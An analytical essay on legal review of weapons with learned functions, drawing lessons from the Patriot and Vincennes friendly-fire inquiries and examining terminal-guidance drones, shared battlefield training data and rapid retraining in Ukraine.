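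Existing interviews and surveys do not show how consistently reviewers judge the same weapon. The SIPRI interviews covered procurement as a whole, and Puscas's interviews for UNIDIR covered interfaces. Researchers could test consistency by sending an invented file on the launcher aircraft to 40 reviewers in several countries and asking each for a decision with reasons. Half would see only the overall error rate of 1 per cent, and the other half would also see the 30 per cent error rate for ambulances. If most reviewers in the first group approved the aircraft without asking for more detail, armed forces would know that they need to change what goes into the file. The researchers could send a similar file to engineers and officers to see whether they notice different problems.

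Legal reviews also require lawyers with the time and standing to object. In February 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and said that military lawyers should not be roadblocks. That September he approved the transfer of up to 600 military lawyers to serve as temporary immigration judges. There seem to be no public figures on how many of them had worked on weapons, so the effect on legal reviews is unknown. Even a small loss could matter, because few lawyers are able to question an engineer about a reward function, and every major update to a learning-based weapon may need a lawyer with that ability.

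## Weapons in use: accidents, field reports and retraining

Lawyers who review a weapon rely on predictions of how it will behave, and its use in war eventually tests those predictions. The most detailed public records concern two air-defence systems that shot down friendly or civilian aircraft, the American Patriot in 2003 and the system aboard the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988. Both systems followed rules written by programmers and learned nothing from data, but the cases are still useful because investigators traced the deaths to particular choices about software, displays and crew training. Drones with learned functions are now in use in Ukraine, but most public information about them comes from their makers and users.

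### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and incoming missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq its job was to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises an inquiry into the loss of a British Tornado jet on the night of 22 March:

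1. The Tornado began its descent towards a base in Kuwait, and its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile.
2. The crew's screen showed a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them.
3. The battery sent the electronic challenge known as IFF (identification friend or foe), which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, and no answer came.
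4. The crew fired, killing both airmen. They had about a minute to decide, rather than the ten seconds that some accounts give Patriot crews.

Of the eight contributory factors the inquiry listed, the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was the most like a labelling decision. Programmers had based the definition on the many types available worldwide, which made it very broad. The inquiry thought it should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The US Army had also trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

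The inquiry used "autonomously" to mean that the battery was operating apart from its headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

American and British officials emphasised different causes. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed the Tornado's IFF equipment and said the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed on both points but counted the rules themselves as a contributing factor because they did not prevent such a mistake. Caplin (2004), the minister who reported the findings to parliament, said no single cause was to blame. Accounts also differ on the crew's competence. The Register (2004) quoted a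 description of the American troops as inexperienced, but the inquiry called the crew fully trained. If the inquiry is right, a more experienced crew might have made the same mistake, because the training itself was at fault.

In April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system identified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. The board's full report is classified, and the board warns in its public summary that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes.

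The board did criticise the Patriot's largely automatic operating philosophy. It would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 friendly flights. They wrongly shot down two of those flights, or about 1 in 20,000. But because real targets were so rare, those two aircraft made up 18 per cent of the eleven targets in the board's account. According to an Army briefing cited in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), crews had also lost some of the skills they needed to tell friendly aircraft from real targets over 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles.

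The board recommended more oversight and control by operators. That alone might not have saved the Tornado, since the crew already decided whether to fire. They needed better information and more practice with false alarms.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes, which carried the Aegis air-defence system, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs those minutes from the ship's data recordings.

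An operator briefly picked up a military identification signal and reported the aircraft as an F-14 fighter. He had set his equipment to listen around the airfield, and it did not automatically follow the airliner, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship sent radio warnings and got no reply. In the last half minute before the captain decided to fire, a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, but the recordings show that it climbed throughout the flight.

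The crew's consoles showed the correct altitude, but the captain's large screens could not display altitude in real time. He relied on spoken reports, and the officer advising him did not check them against his own console.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that Aegis had "performed as designed" and collected accurate data. This conclusion does not show that the design was good, and Crowe also recommended work on the displays, including a way to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

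The officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false report influenced the captain's decision. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, while General George Crist, the regional commander, thought it may have been pivotal.

There are also two explanations for the report. Crist favoured "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress who expect an attack misread data to fit that expectation. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, attributes the report to a change of track numbers. The computer had switched the airliner to a number assigned by another ship and given its old number, 4474, to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain asked about 4474, he received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. This explains one reply, but less obviously the repeated and increasingly agitated reports described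 in the 1988 investigation. Both explanations may be partly true, and they call for different remedies. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon planned to modify the displays and give operators psychological tests.

The Vincennes crew ignored accurate altitude data, so their error was not simply too much trust in their machine. Cox describes something closer to overtrust on a nearby frigate, the USS Sides. Its captain judged the aircraft to be an airliner but kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information.

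### Lessons for learned systems

Several of the choices behind these accidents have close equivalents in a learning-based weapon such as the launcher aircraft.

| Choice made before the accident | Effect | Equivalent in the launcher aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| A very broad definition of an anti-radiation missile | A descending jet matched it | Annotators label every long eight-wheeled vehicle as a launcher |
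| Little practice with false alarms | The crew fired without waiting | Instructors show operators only real launchers |
| A signal detector that did not follow the aircraft | Another aircraft's signal may have made the airliner look military | The display attaches a scout's report to the wrong vehicle |
| No live altitude on the large screens | The captain relied on spoken reports | The operator sees an icon but not the picture behind it |

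Learning would make such mistakes harder to investigate and correct. The Tornado inquiry could examine the Patriot's criteria and say that they were too broad, but investigators of a wrong strike by the launcher aircraft would have no written definition to examine. They would need the exact software version, the sensor pictures and the training images, and would have to alter parts of the sensor pictures to see what affected the result. Repairs would also be less predictable. A programmer who narrows a range of speeds knows which objects the new rule excludes, but retraining a classifier on more pictures of cranes may also change how it classifies fire engines.

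The Patriot's broad definition may have seemed reasonable to programmers preparing for any enemy. Somebody needed to reconsider it before the batteries went to Iraq, where the threat was specific and many friendly jets were flying. A learned classifier needs the same check before deployment, using recent local air traffic as test data.

### Drones that steer the last part of an attack

The learned function that comes up most often in accounts of the war in Ukraine is terminal guidance, in which software steers a drone during the last part of its attack. In outline, it works like this:

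1. The operator flies the drone by video and marks a target, such as a lorry.
2. The software finds the marked object in each new video frame.
3. It steers to keep the object in view until the drone hits it, even if jamming has cut the radio link.

Mother Jones reported in November 2026 that many drones in the war have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 18 seconds. By the American definition such a drone is semi-autonomous, because the operator chose the individual target. But the software still affects who dies. If the operator selects a lorry and the software locks on to an ambulance overtaking it, the drone will hit something the operator never selected, and without a link to the drone the operator cannot stop it.

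The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, published in August 2026, describes two common uses of models trained on the ministry's data. One is terminal guidance. In the other, an unmanned system enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The ministry does not say whether the mission logic requires a person to approve the strike. If it does not, the system is very close to the launcher aircraft.

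The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* (June 2026) says that dozens of AI systems are in use at the front and that interceptor drones already destroy Shahed attack drones autonomously. It adds that one developer can automate 95 per cent of the interception process. The remaining 5 per cent could include the decision to attack, and the 95 per cent figure is not the share of interceptions that succeed.

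Outside accounts add little proof. Nehal Bhuta, a law professor interviewed in *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons* (Fleming, 2025), said that drones Ukraine used in June 2025 followed preprogrammed instructions and used machine learning to select, identify and strike targets deep inside Russia. Bhuta is an independent expert, but he was giving an example in a discussion of law, not reporting the results of an investigation.

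The evidence about Russian drones is weaker still. The 500-metre figure does not separate the two sides in the war. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms* (Bode and Huelss, 2022) cites earlier press reports that the Russian arms maker Kalashnikov had built machine learning into its weapons, but those reports do not show that Russian troops have used the function in Ukraine.

Strike videos cannot show whether a pilot or software is steering, because a drone flying into a lorry looks much the same either way. Engineers who examine a captured drone can find out what its software can do, but they would also need its log to know who controlled a particular attack. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks. It is reasonable to believe that terminal guidance is in use, because many accounts describe it, but there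 is no public basis for estimating how often it selects the wrong object.

### Battlefield footage as training data

Ukraine also collects footage from the front to train the next versions of its software. In January 2026 its new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a plan to share combat data, The Decoder reported. In March the cabinet opened the data to Ukrainian companies and foreign partners. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) quotes Fedorov as saying the collection included millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights.

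Ukraine has two main platforms that give companies access to military images. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* describes one, which is built on software from the American company Palantir. It holds ordinary and thermal images that service members have collected of drones and other aerial targets. More than 100 Ukrainian companies had access to it by June. The other platform, Avengers Labs, opened to Ukrainian companies in August with 5 million annotated frames. Most of the frames come from Delta, the army's system for sharing information about the battlefield, and the ministry keeps adding more.

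Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so even 5 million frames may contain little variety. At 30 frames a second, 5 million consecutive frames would last only about 46 hours. If they came from 50,000 flights instead, with 100 frames from each, the data would be far more varied. The number of flights, places and seasons is therefore a better guide to the data's quality than the number of frames.

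The ministry lists tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aerial targets among the contents. It doesn't mention ambulances, civilian cars or soldiers who are surrendering. They may be in the data, but a classifier trained on too few examples of them could easily mistake them for military targets. Because the data includes infantry, companies can also use it to train systems to recognise people as targets. The ICRC wants states to prohibit the use of autonomous weapons to target people. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media says the videos show soldiers jumping and drivers swerving to avoid drones, but a civilian driver who sees a drone will probably swerve too.

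Sharing the data gives Ukraine's annotators influence over weapons they may never see. If they label ambulances as military lorries, dozens of companies could build the same mistake into their products. A correction would also reach those products if each company retrained its software. But someone has to find the mistake first, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield* says that partners train models without direct access to the sensitive databases. This protects military secrets but might also prevent a foreign lawyer from checking the labels.

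Britain will be the first foreign partner to use Ukraine's Avengers Labs, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. The two countries signed the agreement on 24 August 2026. According to a defence source cited in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026), Britain was considering using the data for target identification and decision support. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* promises "joint assurance" and "proportionate governance" but does not mention legal review. Britain would still have to review any new weapon under Additional Protocol I, and its reviewers would need to know who labelled the Ukrainian images and what rules they followed.

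### Updates made in days

The Ukrainian announcements don't include how long it takes for new footage to change the software on a drone. Frequent updates are plausible because the data and the enemy's countermeasures change constantly. For example, if the enemy hung a new kind of net over its launchers on Monday, crews could send in footage on Tuesday, annotators could label it on Wednesday, and engineers could have a retrained classifier by Friday.

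It is not clear who would review Friday's version. The criteria the ministry lists for joining Avengers Labs cover ownership, sanctions and links to Russia but not legal review, though the full list is in a cabinet resolution. Ukraine reportedly reviews products before listing them, but that review would not necessarily cover a version that a company releases a month later.

Testing has the same difficulty. The earlier 1 per cent bound required 300 test flights, which would mean 100 a day if the engineers had only three days. They can save time by running the new classifier on old footage and comparing its outputs with the labels. This works well for recognition but less well for steering, because if the new software would have turned left where the old drone turned right, the footage does not show what the camera would have seen next.

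Rapid updates give operators more influence in one respect, because a crew whose drone chased the wrong lorry can send in the footage and perhaps see the fault corrected within weeks. Patriot crews, by contrast, had to fight with criteria that programmers had written to cover missiles worldwide. But sending in footage, even a lot of it, may not give operators any say in what the labels mean or how many wrong strikes to accept.

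Operators' reports are also likely to be one-sided. Suppose the launcher aircraft misses 20 launchers in a month and strikes 20 other vehicles. Crews learn of 16 of the missed launchers, because those launchers later fire, but of only two wrong strikes, because nobody can visit the sites. The engineers therefore hear eight times as many complaints about missed launchers as about wrong strikes, and will be tempted to lower the strike threshold. Reports from civilians, hospitals and investigators would correct some of this imbalance, but may take months to arrive.

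If an air force lets automated tests clear minor updates, those could include a correction that keeps a drone tracking the vehicle its operator marked. A change to what the software counts as a launcher should still wait for a lawyer's review, even if the engineers finish both updates on the same day. In a war of survival, commanders will press for exceptions, and some may be justified, but somebody should record who approved each one and test the software afterwards.

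Bode and Huelss argue that the development, testing and use of weapons can set standards before governments agree on law. Rapid updating could set such a standard, because armies that get used to fielding retrained weapons within days may come to treat a quick automated check as sufficient review without ever debating whether it is.

### What field evidence cannot show

Field reports can mislead even when they are accurate. A company that publishes 40 videos of successful strikes could have a success rate of 80 per cent if it made 50 attempts, or 10 per cent if it made 400. Casualty figures can also be too broad. Mother Jones cites a UN report that drone strikes caused more than 80 per cent of 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026. Some of these strikes were by semi-autonomous drones, but the figure does not show how many people those drones harmed, or whether their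 software was at fault.

Detection rates depend on the total number of targets, which may be impossible to know. The Ukrainian ministry says its software detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets in drone video, but it does not say how it counted the ones the software missed. Suppose an area contains 100 launchers, the software detects 70, and analysts later find 10 of the other 30. They will calculate a detection rate of 70 out of 80, or 87.5 per cent, although the true rate is 70 per cent.

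The ministry gives no false-alarm rate either. The software processes more than 100,000 video streams a month, so one false alarm per ten streams would mean more than 10,000 a month. Human analysts can discard these as long as the software only marks targets for them. If a drone used the same model to choose its own targets, no analyst would be there to discard the false alarms.

Field results also do not show how a different design would have performed, because crews may use different designs against different targets. Suppose guided and ordinary drones both hit 60 per cent of parked vehicles and 20 per cent of moving ones. If crews sent three-quarters of the guided drones but only a quarter of the ordinary ones against parked vehicles, and the rest against moving ones, the guided drones would hit 50 per cent of their targets and the ordinary ones 30 per cent, even though the guidance made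 no difference. To measure the effect of the guidance, the army would have to compare the two kinds on similar targets, preferably by choosing at random which drone to use.

Official accounts can be wrong as well. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first described Flight 655 as diving and outside its air corridor. The ship's recordings contradicted him within weeks. A small attack drone may leave no such record, because the impact destroys the drone. If jamming has cut its link and it is steering itself, it also cannot send back pictures of what it hit. Investigators and the engineers who train the next version are therefore likely to have the least evidence about the attacks in which the software has the most control.
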